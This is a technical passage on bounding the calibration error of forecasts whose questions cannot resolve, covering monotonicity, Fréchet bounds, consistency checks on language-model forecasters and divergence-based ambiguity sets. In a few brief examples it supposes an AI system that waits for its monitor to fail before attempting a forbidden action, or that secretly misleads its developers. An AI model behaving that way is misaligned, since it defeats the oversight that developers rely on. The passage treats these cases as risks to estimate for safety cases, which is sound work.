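Often the supported questions lie on only one side of the unsupported one, so they give only a lower or an upper bound. If the resolved questions have horizons of up to ten years, and 14% of the ten-year questions come true, then the frequency at twenty years is at least 14% but could be 100%. Severity thresholds are more useful to someone worried about large harms, because they give an upper bound. If 2% of deployments lead to an accident with at least 10 deaths, at most 2% lead to one with at least 1,000.

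In the example of 1,000 AI deployments, suppose the 400 unsupported ones are no more dangerous than a supported kind that leads to harm 8% of the time. With a forecast of 3%, the gap between the forecast and their rate of harm is then at most 0.05, and the upper bound on calibration error falls from 0.388 to $0.4\times0.05=0.02$. But if we know only that they are at least as dangerous as the supported deployments, the upper bound stays at 0.388. This is the more likely situation when the new systems are more capable than the old ones.

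The order is certain only between two versions of the same question. It can fail across a collection of questions, because people ask about different events at different horizons. If the one-year questions are mostly about elections and the twenty-year questions are mostly about fusion power and cities on Mars, $\mu$ may well decrease as the horizon grows.

### Monotonicity in a study of peer review

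Some computer-science conferences partly randomize which reviewer gets which paper, to make collusion harder. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) used this randomness in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* to estimate how well other assignment rules would have matched reviewers to papers. Their data came from a workshop with 95 papers and 35 reviewers, and from the AI conference AAAI 2022, with 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers. They measured match quality by reviewers' ratings of their own expertise on each paper, from 1 to 4 at the workshop and from 0 to 5 at AAAI. The other rules would have made some pairings that the original rule never made, so overlap fails.

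Each pairing of a reviewer with a paper has two or three features: how closely the paper's text resembles the reviewer's past work, how eagerly the reviewer bid for the paper and, at AAAI, how well the paper's subject areas match the reviewer's. Monotonicity means that if one pairing scores at least as high as another on every feature, and higher on at least one, its reviewer's expertise is at least as high as that of the other pairing's reviewer.

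Saveski and colleagues imposed this order on individual ratings, but real ratings sometimes violate it. Among observed pairings that the order ranks, about 80% of comparisons at the workshop and 76% at AAAI obeyed it. Their linear program therefore first finds the values closest to the observed ratings that obey the order. Among those solutions, it then minimizes or maximizes the unobserved ratings. Khan and colleagues consider the resulting bounds suboptimal because one program does both the fitting and the bounding.

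For forecasting, the order should apply to frequencies. Suppose one kind of question resolves "yes" 30% of the time and a higher-ranked kind 40%. If the answers are independent, the lower-ranked question resolves "yes" and the higher-ranked one "no" in $0.3\times0.6=18\%$ of pairs, even though $\mu$ is monotone.

At AAAI, the bounds without assumptions were too wide to compare the rules. Assuming monotonicity narrowed them enough to indicate that expertise would have been lower if text similarity had received a quarter of the weight or less and subject areas the rest. At the workshop, even the bounds without assumptions indicated that moderately increasing the weight on text similarity would have raised expertise. But with more than 90% of the weight on text similarity, so many pairings fell outside the support that every interval widened.

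Saveski and colleagues report exact intervals for a side experiment, in which they compared the best and worst assignments (by total similarity score) that used only supported pairings. The only unknown ratings there were those of reviews that never arrived. The widths of their 95% intervals were:

| Assignment | No assumption | Monotonicity | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop, best | 0.0930 | 0.0231 | 0.0246 |
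| Workshop, worst | 0.0605 | 0.0465 | 0.0416 |
| AAAI, best | 0.1294 | 0.0027 | 0.0045 |
| AAAI, worst | 0.1255 | 0.0025 | 0.0047 |

All of these widths are probably too small, because the formula for the intervals divides the variance of an estimated average by the number of reviews, and that variance already includes the division. If the assignments of different papers were independent, reweighting alone would give a standard error of roughly 0.035 at AAAI, more than ten times the monotonicity widths. The three columns are still comparable because the same formula produced them. But the difference between the two workshop assignments, which Saveski and colleagues call clear, could easily be sampling error.

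### Implications

Some claims never resolve because nobody can establish a cause. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for 200 claims of the form "sabotage will cause an outage at this power station this year". Investigators may never find out whether sabotage caused an outage, but everyone will know whether an outage happened. A sabotage claim can't be true unless there was an outage, so the sabotage claims are true at most as often as the corresponding outage claims.

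Suppose 6% of the Bs came true and the mean forecast for the As was 0.15. Let $T_k$ be the share of the As with forecast $v_k$, let $f_k$ be the unknown frequency of "yes" among them, and let $f_A\le0.06$ be the overall frequency. Then

$$\sum_k T_k\,|v_k-f_k|\;\ge\;\Big|\sum_k T_k\,(v_k-f_k)\Big|=|0.15-f_A|\;\ge\;0.09 .$$

No A has resolved, so $\lambda=1$, and the lower bound would be zero without assumptions. But the implication lets us prove that the forecaster is miscalibrated on questions that will never resolve.

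The lower bound can be larger if we compute it separately for each forecast value. Suppose half of the As had a forecast of 0.02 and their Bs came true 10% of the time, while the other half had a forecast of 0.28 and their Bs came true 2% of the time. The averages are still 0.15 and 0.06, but the second half alone contributes at least $0.5\times(0.28-0.02)=0.13$ to the calibration error.

An implication also lowers the upper bound on the error. If every forecast was 0.15, the error is largest when no A is true, so it lies between 0.09 and 0.15. Without assumptions it could be as high as 0.85. Lowering the upper bound may be the more valuable result for a safety case. Suppose the forecast for each A was 1% and the Bs came true 2% of the time. Then at most 2% of the As were true, so the calibration error is at most 0.01. Reaching the same 2% limit without assumptions required almost 99% of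 the target to be supported. This works only if the unresolvable harm has a rare, resolvable consequence. "The AI system will secretly mislead its developers" implies that the developers will run it, but that implication gives no useful bound because they almost certainly will run it.

Links in the other direction give lower limits. If investigators prove sabotage at 4% of the stations, the As are true at least 4% of the time. A mean forecast of 1% is then at least 3 percentage points too low.

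If the 200 pairs are a random sample from a larger target, the 6% has a standard error of about 0.017. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the frequency of the Bs is then 0.088, so the gap on the As is at least 0.062. If the Bs haven't resolved yet either, their frequency has to come from earlier outages, which requires the covariate shift assumption again. A difference in wording can also break the implication, since A no longer implies B if A covers any outage and B covers only outages longer than four hours.

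### Fréchet bounds

A conjunction can be unresolvable even when both of its parts resolve. Suppose an AI system attempts a forbidden action in 10% of its deployments, and the monitor fails at the critical moment in 4% of them, but two separate teams keep the records and nobody can match them. If the two parts have frequencies $a$ and $b$ over the same cases, the frequency of both together lies between

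$$\max\{0,\;a+b-1\}\quad\text{and}\quad\min\{a,b\}.$$

These are the *Fréchet bounds*. The upper bound holds because "A and B" implies each part. The lower bound holds because A is false in a share $1-a$ of cases and B in a share $1-b$, so both are true in a share of at least $1-(1-a)-(1-b)=a+b-1$. For "A or B", the lower bound is $\max\{a,b\}$ and the upper bound is $\min\{1,a+b\}$.

In the example, an attempt coincides with a failed monitor in 0 to 4% of deployments. The rate would be 0.4% if the two events were independent, but it could reach 4% if the system waits for the monitor to fail. The same problem affects stacked safeguards. If three safeguards each fail 5% of the time and are independent, all three fail together in 0.0125% of cases, but without independence the Fréchet upper bound is 5%, however many safeguards of the same quality are added.

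### Consistency checks on forecasters

The same logical rules apply to the forecasts themselves, and we can check whether the forecasts follow them without knowing any answers. A set of forecasts is *coherent* if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*). If the second forecast is lower, at least one of the two is wrong, but the check can't show which.

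Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 often broke such rules, for instance by forecasting that sports records would get worse in later years. They found inconsistencies even in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than people. When they rotated and mirrored 200,000 positions in ways that cannot affect the outcome of the game, the engine's evaluation changed in 0.6% of cases by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

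In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten checks and ran most of their forecasters on 500 groups of related questions per check, drawn from forecasting platforms and news articles. They counted an inconsistency as a violation if it was at least as bad as giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation. The table shows how often o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, violated five of the checks. The last column gives the correlation, across forecasters, between the size of the violations and the Brier score, for which lower is better.

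| Check | Violations (platforms / news) | Correlation with Brier score (platforms / news) |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation sum to 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| An implied claim is at least as likely | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| Fréchet bounds for "and" | 24% / 23% | 0.68 / 0.54 |
| Fréchet bounds for "or" | 48% / 48% | 0.14 / −0.24 |
| $P(A)\,P(B\mid A)=P(A\text{ and }B)$ | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |

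The correlations are mostly positive, but they come from a small number of forecasters, and model strength may explain them, since stronger models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more coherent, it did better on the checks they targeted, but its accuracy did not reliably improve. Passing a coherence check doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation check.

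Newer models vary widely in how incoherent their probabilities are. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked fifteen models for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, it asked about 14 events, each in a separate session. It measured incoherence as the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities. This equals the smallest $\delta$ such that moving each probability by at most $\delta$ makes the set coherent.

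Average incoherence was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranked the models in largely the same order. For forecasts of returns two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody can score yet, incoherence was between 0.007 and 0.008. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a gut feeling that the probability was 70%, increased incoherence up to tenfold. Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once nearly eliminated incoherence, so a low value may only mean that the forecaster saw the related questions together.

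Checking many forecasts at once can take a lot of computation, because even 30 logically unrelated claims allow more than a billion combinations of answers. Situational Intelligence's *How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims* (2026) asks more generally whether anyone can verify in polynomial time that a predictor's many conditional probabilities are consistent. It connects the question to AI safety approaches that rely on honest predictions of unwanted events.

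Proving an inconsistency can be quick once someone has found it. *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions* (2026) covers predictors that give nonzero probabilities for $X$ given $Y$ and for $Y$ given $X$. If the two sets of answers conflict, two values of $X$ and two of $Y$ are enough to prove it. Suppose a forecaster gives a market crash a 20% chance if a party wins and a 10% chance if it loses, but gives the party a 50% chance of winning whether or not there is a crash. The first pair of answers implies an odds ratio of 2.25 between winning and a crash, and the second pair implies a ratio of 1, so no joint distribution fits both. However, finding such a conflict may take a long time when $X$ and $Y$ have many possible values.

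### What incoherence proves about calibration

Suppose none of the power-station questions has resolved, and the mean forecast is 0.15 for the As and 0.06 for the Bs. Since $f_A\le f_B$,

$$(0.15-f_A)+(f_B-0.06)\ge0.09 .$$

The calibration errors on the As and the Bs therefore add up to at least 0.09, whatever the answers are, but we can't tell how much of the error belongs to each. Once the Bs resolve and 6% of them come true, we know that the As have an error of at least 0.09. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves more generally that one can't attribute such a bound to a particular question without assumptions about the others.

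Incoherence on individual questions is weaker evidence of miscalibration. In one of Kato's examples, an event happens half the time. The forecaster always gives it a probability of 0 or 1 and is always right, but always gives its negation 50%. Each pair of forecasts sums to 0.5 or 1.5, so at least one of the two misstates what the forecaster knows, yet the forecaster is perfectly calibrated on both questions. In another example, the average distance from coherence is 3/16, but the largest calibration error that anyone can prove from the forecasts alone is 1/16.

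Kato also computed lower bounds for four AI models that answered yes-or-no questions about how to label items in two datasets. Seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset gave positive bounds, between 0.029 and 0.194. The eighth did not pass the pilot stage.

A bound of zero means only that the check found no proof of miscalibration. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Likewise, the forecaster in the 1,000-deployment example can give 3% to harm and 97% to no harm every time and pass every check, even in world B, where harm follows all 400 unsupported deployments.

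## Ambiguity sets built on f-divergences and likelihood ratios

World B passes every consistency check, so ruling it out requires assuming a limit on how far unseen cases differ from seen ones. Researchers in optimization and machine learning usually set this limit on the distribution as a whole. They consider every distribution within a given distance of the data and report the worst result among them. These distributions form the *ambiguity set*, and the distance is its *radius*.

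### The f-divergence ball and its worst case

Let $S$ now describe resolved questions together with their answers, and let $Q$ be any other distribution over questions and answers. An *f-divergence* compares the two through their density ratio:

$$D_\varphi(Q\,\|\,S)=E_S\!\left[\varphi\!\left(\frac{Q(X,Y)}{S(X,Y)}\right)\right],$$

where $\varphi$ is a convex function with $\varphi(1)=0$. The choice $\varphi(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $\varphi(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the $\chi^2$ divergence that we used to measure thin overlap. The *f-divergence ball* of radius $\rho$ contains every $Q$ with $D_\varphi(Q\,\|\,S)\le\rho$.

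Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use such balls to train models that should still do well if the population shifts or a hard subgroup becomes more common. They choose the model whose worst-case average loss over the ball is smallest. The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but convex duality reduces the search for the worst one to a search over two numbers, $\tau$ and $\eta$. For a loss $\ell$,

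$$\sup_{Q:\,D_\varphi(Q\|S)\le\rho}E_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\tau\ge0,\;\eta}\left\{\tau\,E_S\!\left[\varphi^*\!\left(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\tau}\right)\right]+\tau\rho+\eta\right\},$$

where $\varphi^*(s)=\sup_{t\ge0}\{st-\varphi(t)\}$. For the $\chi^2$ divergence, one number is enough, and the worst case is

$$\inf_{\eta}\left\{\sqrt{1+\rho}\;\sqrt{E_S\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}+\eta\right\},$$

where $(z)_+$ means $\max(z,0)$. Losses below $\eta$ drop out, so the worst case depends on the upper tail of the losses. If the radius is small enough that the best $\eta$ lies below every loss, the formula simplifies to $E_S[\ell]+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_S(\ell)}$.

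In the earlier example with short- and long-horizon questions, the target's $\chi^2$ divergence from the source was 4/3, and the rate of "yes" was 0.50 on the target and 0.30 on resolved questions. If only the mix of questions may change, the loss is $\mu(x)$, which is 0.2 or 0.6 and has variance 0.03. The worst case is then $0.30+\sqrt{\tfrac43\times0.03}=0.50$. This equals the target's actual rate because, with two kinds of question, the worst distribution at that radius is the target. If the answers may change too, the loss is $Y$, which has variance 0.21, and the worst case rises to 0.83. Duchi and Namkoong allow both changes because they assume no knowledge of the target, and they acknowledge that this is more conservative than most domain adaptation.

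Sets that allow heavier reweighting also make learning slower. If $\varphi(t)$ grows like $t^k$ with $k$ between 1 and 2, the learned model's excess worst-case loss shrinks like $n^{-(k-1)/k}$. Duchi and Namkoong prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Halving the excess loss takes 4 times as much data for $k=2$ and 32 times as much for $k=1.25$.

They also point out that many published guarantees for "robust" methods use a radius that shrinks as the sample grows. Such a ball allows for sampling error in the estimate of $S$, but protecting against a difference between $S$ and $T$ requires a fixed radius.

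### No radius reaches a new kind of question

Like the $\chi^2$ divergence, $KL(T\,\|\,S)$ is infinite when overlap fails. A ball of any finite radius therefore excludes every target with $\lambda>0$. Duchi and Namkoong include this restriction in their definition, which allows only distributions that assign zero probability wherever the source does.

In the example of 1,000 AI deployments, the supported deployments all lead to harm 3% of the time. If only the mix of deployments may change, reweighting can't change that rate, so the "robust" calibration error is zero at every radius, while the actual error in world B is 0.388. If the answers may change too, the worst-case rate of harm grows with the radius and reaches 100% at a KL radius of $\log(1/0.03)\approx3.5$. At smaller radii, the bound may happen to exceed the true rate, but the usual guarantee doesn't apply because it requires the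 target to be in the ball.

The same problem can arise even without a new kind of question. In practice, one draws the ball around a sample, and a sample of 10,000 resolved questions gives zero probability to every question outside it. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that such a ball can cover only discrete distributions unless it contains every distribution. With continuous features such as text embeddings, even $S$ lies outside the ball around its own sample.

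Liu and colleagues fix this by combining KL divergence with a distance that lets probability move to nearby points (Wasserstein or Lévy–Prokhorov). They want to correct the optimism that comes from choosing a decision and evaluating it on the same data, and any amount of this smoothing is enough for that guarantee. But covering a new kind of question requires letting probability move at least as far as the distance from the resolvable questions to the new ones, so the guarantee then depends mostly on the transport distance.

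### Divergences that allow new support

Whether $D_\varphi(T\,\|\,S)$ can be finite when $T$ includes questions outside the support of $S$ depends on how fast $\varphi$ grows. If $T$ places mass $\lambda$ on such questions, they contribute $c\lambda$ to the divergence, where $c=\lim_{t\to\infty}\varphi(t)/t$. For KL and $\chi^2$, $c$ is infinite, so any $\lambda>0$ makes the divergence infinite. For total variation, $\varphi(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$ and $c=\tfrac12$. For reverse KL, $KL(S\,\|\,T)$, $\varphi(t)=-\log t$ and $c=0$.

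The ball still has to be large enough. A lemma by Jung and Kang (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*, gives the divergence between a distribution and the same distribution restricted to an event. If we take the distribution to be $T$ and the event to be that a question is supported, the lemma gives

$$D_\varphi(S\,\|\,T)\;\ge\;(1-\lambda)\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)+\lambda\,\varphi(0),$$

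with equality if $S$ is exactly the supported part of $T$. For total variation, the right-hand side is $\lambda$. For $KL(S\,\|\,T)$, where $\varphi(t)=t\log t$ in this order of the arguments, it is $-\log(1-\lambda)$. A reverse-KL ball of radius $r$ can therefore include targets with off-support shares up to $1-e^{-r}$.

In the running example with forecasts of 5%, 40% and 90%, the overall $\lambda$ is 0.56, so total variation needs a radius of at least 0.56 and reverse KL at least 0.82. Balls that large are worse than having no assumptions at all. Even if the resolved questions have exactly the same mix as the supported part of the target, we get:

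| Method | Possible overall rate of "yes" |
|---|---|
| No assumptions about unsupported answers | 0.11 to 0.67 |
| Total variation, radius 0.56 | 0 to 0.80 |
| Reverse KL, radius 0.82 | 0 to 0.83 |

The total variation ball allows a calibration error of about 0.60, compared with 0.451 without assumptions, because it does not use what we know about the target questions. Its worst case puts all the new probability on questions with a forecast of 5% and an answer of "yes", although we know that some of the unsupported questions are in other bins.

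We could add that knowledge by fixing the list of target questions and assuming covariate shift on the support. The ball then has no effect, because an off-support question adds $c\,T(x)$ to the divergence whatever its answer is. Worlds A and B are therefore equally far from $S$, so any ball that contains one contains the other, and the upper bound is again 0.451.

### Limiting the answers instead

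We know the target questions and are uncertain only about their answers, so it makes more sense to put the ambiguity set on the answers. For each off-support question $x$, we choose a *reference frequency* $\mu_0(x)$ and limit how far $\mu(x)$ may differ from it. The table compares three such limits. Its last column uses the supported frequency in each bin of the running example (0.04, 0.45 and 0.85) as the reference for that bin's unsupported questions.

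| Limit on $\mu$ | Highest frequency if $\mu_0=0.04$ | Upper bound on calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| KL: $\mu\log\frac{\mu}{\mu_0}+(1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\mu_0}\le0.176$ | 0.20 | 0.137 |
| Total variation: $\lvert\mu-\mu_0\rvert\le0.1$ | 0.14 | 0.070 |
| Odds ratio between 1/5 and 5 | 0.17 | 0.145 |

A frequency of 0.04 means odds of 1 to 24. Multiplying those odds by five gives 5 to 24, which is a frequency of 5/29, or about 0.17. The total variation limit is the same as the earlier smoothness limit with $Ld=0.1$, so it gives the same calibration bound.

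When the reference frequency is 0.04, the KL limit allows a higher frequency than the odds-ratio limit, yet it gives a smaller bound on calibration error. This is because most of the possible error is in the 40% bin, where the reference frequency is 0.45 and the KL limit allows frequencies only up to 0.74, compared with 0.80 for the odds-ratio limit. Comparing such limits by their effect on a single frequency can therefore mislead.

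All three limits apply to each question separately, so the worst cases in different bins can occur together. Adding up the bins' worst cases therefore gives a sharp bound, which wasn't always true under smoothness.

If none of 50 similar questions resolved "yes", the natural estimate of the reference frequency is $\mu_0=0$, and the KL and odds-ratio limits then allow no frequency except zero, however loose they are. This is the problem of missing support again, with "yes" as the missing outcome. A limit on total variation avoids this. Another option is to use a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit as the reference, which is about 5.8% for 0 out of 50. An odds ratio of 5 then allows frequencies up to 24%.

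The larger difficulty is that the reference for an off-support question is itself an extrapolation. In the earlier example where the frequency of "yes" rose with the time horizon, the resolved questions ended at 12 months. The reference at 24 months could be 0.14 if we hold the last frequency constant, 0.32 if we continue the slope, or 0.38 if we continue the curve. If we let the probability of each answer at most double or halve, the corresponding intervals for the frequency are 0.07 to 0.28, 0.16 to 0.64, and 0.19 to 0.69. The first interval excludes both of the other references. The radius measures only how uncertain the answers are once the reference is fixed, so a narrow interval around a badly chosen reference can exclude the true frequency.

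### Likelihood-ratio limits

A rule that probabilities can at most double or halve is a *likelihood-ratio limit*. Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, use such limits to apply the results of a randomized trial to a different population. Patients with the same recorded features may respond differently in the two populations, for example because a gene that affects the drug's metabolism is more common in the target population. Asiaee and colleagues assume that, for patients with the same features and treatment, the probability density of every outcome in the target population is between $1/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$ times its density in the trial. With $\Lambda=1$, this is the covariate shift assumption.

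To make the average outcome as high as possible, one multiplies the probability of the highest outcomes by $\Lambda$ and that of the lowest by $1/\Lambda$, switching at the point where the probabilities still add up to one. For a yes-or-no answer, this gives a highest frequency of

$$\mu^+=\begin{cases}\Lambda\,\mu_0 & \text{if }\mu_0\le\dfrac{1}{1+\Lambda},\\[2mm] 1-\dfrac{1-\mu_0}{\Lambda} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

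With $\Lambda=2$, the three references in the running example can rise from 0.04 to 0.08, from 0.45 to 0.725, and from 0.85 to 0.925. Computing the lowest frequencies in the same way gives an upper bound of 0.101 on the calibration error. Asiaee and colleagues prove that their bounds are sharp. They prefer limiting the ratio for every outcome to limiting an f-divergence, which controls only the average distortion and can permit a very large ratio for a rare outcome.

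In their main simulation, with 500 trial participants, a standard bootstrap interval that ignored the outcome shift was 0.80 wide and contained the true effect about 70% of the time. The intervals from the likelihood-ratio limit did better:

| $\Lambda$ | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 97.6% | 1.36 |
| 1.5 | 99.3% | 1.63 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 2.76 |

The simulation results also depend heavily on $\Lambda$. At $\Lambda=1$ coverage was close to zero, and raising $\Lambda$ from 1.4 to 2 doubled the width. An analyst with real data doesn't observe coverage, so they can't use it to choose among these values.

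Their algorithm sorts the trial outcomes and shifts as much probability as possible to the highest ones. The theorem requires the probabilities to add up to one for every combination of features, but the algorithm requires this only for each treatment group as a whole. Suppose half of the questions come true 10% of the time and the other half 90%. With $\Lambda=2$, the sharp upper limits are 0.20 and 0.95, or 0.575 on average. Pooling the questions, as the algorithm does, gives 0.75. For forecasts, one should apply the formula for $\mu^+$ to each kind of question separately and then average.

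The method also requires the features of the trial and target populations to overlap, because it reweights trial participants to match the target. For off-support questions, we can use the same limit but still have to supply the reference distribution.

### Bounded differences in a study of loans

Rambachan and colleagues limit the difference between two frequencies directly. In their credit-scoring problem, let $\mu_1(x)$ be the default rate among applicants with features $x$ who received a loan, and $\mu_0(x)$ the unknown rate among those who did not. They assume

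$$\underline\delta(x)\;\le\;\mu_0(x)-\mu_1(x)\;\le\;\overline\delta(x),$$

with limits that the researcher chooses. (Here $\mu_0$ is the unknown frequency and $\mu_1$ serves as the reference.) Setting both limits to zero means that the two groups default equally often. One version lets $\mu_0(x)$ range from $\underline\Gamma$ to $\overline\Gamma$ times $\mu_1(x)$.

They applied this version to 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which led to a loan. They fixed $\underline\Gamma=1$, which assumes that applicants without a loan were at least as likely to default as similar applicants with one, and varied $\overline\Gamma$. The credit score's mean squared error (its Brier score) was 0.143 if similar applicants in the two groups were equally likely to default. With $\overline\Gamma=2$, it lay between 0.138 and 0.182.

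These errors are oddly high. Only 2% of the funded loans defaulted within five months, so a forecast of 2% for everyone would have given an error of about 0.02. Perhaps the evaluation data contained a larger share of defaults. The results still show how such an analysis works, but they are weak evidence of how accurate the bank's forecasts were.

Two errors can sometimes be ranked even when neither is known exactly. If applicants with and without loans were alike, the score's error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the others. The bounds on these two errors begin to overlap only at $\overline\Gamma=1.69$. The score is therefore less accurate for poorer applicants unless some applicants without a loan were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar applicants with one.

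The assumptions can also change decisions. Rambachan and colleagues trained a second score to predict the highest default rate allowed by $\overline\Gamma=2$. If the bank funded only the least risky third of applications, switching to this score would reverse the decision for 10.1% of all applications.

In our running example, setting $\underline\Gamma=1$ and $\overline\Gamma=2$ puts the calibration error between 0.017 and 0.134. The lower bound is well above the 0.002 we had without assumptions because the supported questions in the 40% bin come true 45% of the time, and if the unsupported ones come true at least as often, the forecast of 40% must be too low.

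Limits can also come from a proxy that is available for every case. Rambachan and colleagues mention default on another product, such as a credit card, and assume that the proxy matches the true outcome equally often in both groups. For AI deployments, the proxy could be an automated monitor's verdict. Suppose the verdict matches the truth in 95% of supported deployments, and the monitor flags 3% of the unsupported ones as harmful. If it is also right 95% of the time there, the true rate of harm is between 2% and 8%. The rate is 8% if all the errors are missed harms, and 2% if all the flags are false alarms and the remaining errors are missed harms. This avoids extrapolating the rate of harm but assumes that the monitor's accuracy carries over, which is doubtful if new systems fail in ways that the monitor wasn't built to detect.

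### Radii computed from the data

Jung and Kang bound the effect of a treatment when an unrecorded factor may influence both who takes it and how they fare. They don't have to choose a radius, because it depends only on $e$, the share of people with given features who took the treatment. The outcomes of those who took it are the outcomes that everyone with those features would have had under treatment, restricted to an event of probability $e$. The earlier lemma then gives a radius of $-\log e$ for KL divergence and $1-e$ for total variation.

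In a forecast bin, $e$ corresponds to the supported share $1-\lambda_k$. In the 5% bin of the running example, half of the questions are supported, and 4% of those come true. The KL radius is $\log2\approx0.69$, which allows an overall frequency in the bin of up to 0.58. The total variation radius is 0.5, which allows up to 0.54. The highest possible frequency without assumptions was 0.52.

So for yes-or-no answers, the divergences give no tighter interval than the one without assumptions. That interval uses the same two numbers, the supported frequency and the supported share, and it is sharp, so every valid interval computed from those numbers alone must contain it. Combining several divergences, as Jung and Kang do, doesn't change this. As overlap vanishes, the KL radius grows without limit and the total variation radius approaches 1, so in the limit neither excludes anything. Jung and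 Kang's theory assumes that $e$ stays above some positive constant.

Jung and Kang developed the method mainly for outcomes with no known upper limit, which Manski's bound can't handle. But if the outcome has no upper limit at all, their upper bound is infinite too. Moving a small probability $\epsilon$ to outcomes above $M$ changes the distribution by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation, or $-\log(1-\epsilon)$ in their KL divergence, but adds roughly $\epsilon M$ to the average, and $M$ can be arbitrarily large. They report finite intervals in simulations with heavy-tailed noise, but these intervals probably depend on the largest outcomes in the sample.

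### Why calibration error needs bins

The dual formula applies to the average of a fixed loss, such as the Brier score, where $(p(X)-Y)^2$ is the same function under every distribution. It does not apply to calibration error, which takes the absolute value after averaging. A "yes" raises the calibration error if the forecast in its bin is too low and lowers it if the forecast is too high, and which of these holds depends on $Q$.

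With bins, we can use the same sign patterns $s$ as under smoothness. The calibration error under $Q$ is the largest of the averages $E_Q[\ell_s]$, where

$$\ell_s(X,Y)=\sum_k s_k\,1_k(X)\,(v_k-Y).$$

Each $\ell_s$ is a fixed loss, so we can apply the dual formula once for each pattern and take the largest result.

Without bins, this calculation can greatly overestimate calibration error on real data. If a forecaster gives 1,000 coin tosses 1,000 slightly different probabilities, all close to 50%, each group of equal forecasts contains only one toss. The gap between forecast and outcome is then about 0.5 in every group, so the forecaster appears to have a calibration error of about 0.5 even before we consider any shift.

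A bound on the Brier score also bounds the calibration error. The expected value of a proper score such as Brier's is the sum of a calibration term and a *refinement* term, which measures how much uncertainty remains once we know the forecast (recalled in Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024, *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*). For the Brier score, the calibration term is the average squared gap, so the calibration error is at most the square root of the score. In the running example, the Brier score can be as high as 0.410 without assumptions. This limits the calibration error only to 0.64, which is worse than the direct bound of 0.451.

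A forecaster trained to have the lowest worst-case score may also be badly calibrated. Verma and colleagues show that minimizing the worst-case loss over a set of distributions can leave very different calibration errors on different members of the set. Suppose we know only that a certain kind of event happens between 10% and 50% of the time. A forecast of 50% has the lowest worst-case Brier score, because it scores 0.25 whatever the true frequency is. But if the event happens 10% of the time, that forecast is off by 40 percentage points, while a forecast of 30% would never be off by more than 20.

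## Ambiguity sets built on Wasserstein distance

Unlike the KL and $\chi^2$ divergences, Wasserstein distance depends partly on how far apart questions are, so it distinguishes new questions that closely resemble resolved ones from those that don't.

### Moving one distribution onto another

Let $S$ and $T$ again be distributions of questions without their answers. A *transport plan* $\pi$ turns $S$ into $T$ by moving an amount of probability $\pi(x,x')$ from $x$ to $x'$. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan:

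$$W(S,T)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{x,x'}\pi(x,x')\,d(x,x').$$

Suppose half of the resolved questions have a horizon of one year and half of three years, while half of the target questions have a horizon of three years and half of five. We can match the target by moving each half by two years, or by leaving the three-year half alone and moving the one-year half by four years. Both plans move the questions by two years on average, and no plan has a smaller average, so $W=2$.

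If the target horizons are instead five and seven years, no target question has the same horizon as a resolved one, but $W$ only rises to 4. If they are 50 and 52 years, $W=49$. In both cases, the KL divergence is infinite and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) uses Wasserstein distance for this reason.

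Now take any function $h$ that changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. Probability that moves a distance $d$ changes $h$ by at most $Kd$, and the average of $d$ under the cheapest plan is $W$, so

$$\big|E_T[h(X)]-E_S[h(X)]\big|\le K\,W(S,T).$$

This is the *Kantorovich–Rubinstein inequality*. With $h=\mu$, it implies that the overall rate of "yes" on the target differs from the rate on resolved questions by at most $L\,W$.

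Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound how badly a model trained on the source does on the target, and their bound includes a term of the same form. They give an example in which the loss actually grows in proportion to $W$. Training against the worst case in a ball replaces $W$ in that term with the distance from the ball to the target, but adds a penalty that grows with its radius.

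### The worst case over a ball

The Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ contains every distribution $Q$ with $W(Q,S)\le\rho$. It can include questions of a new kind if they are close to resolved questions or rare enough. The highest average of $h$ over the ball is

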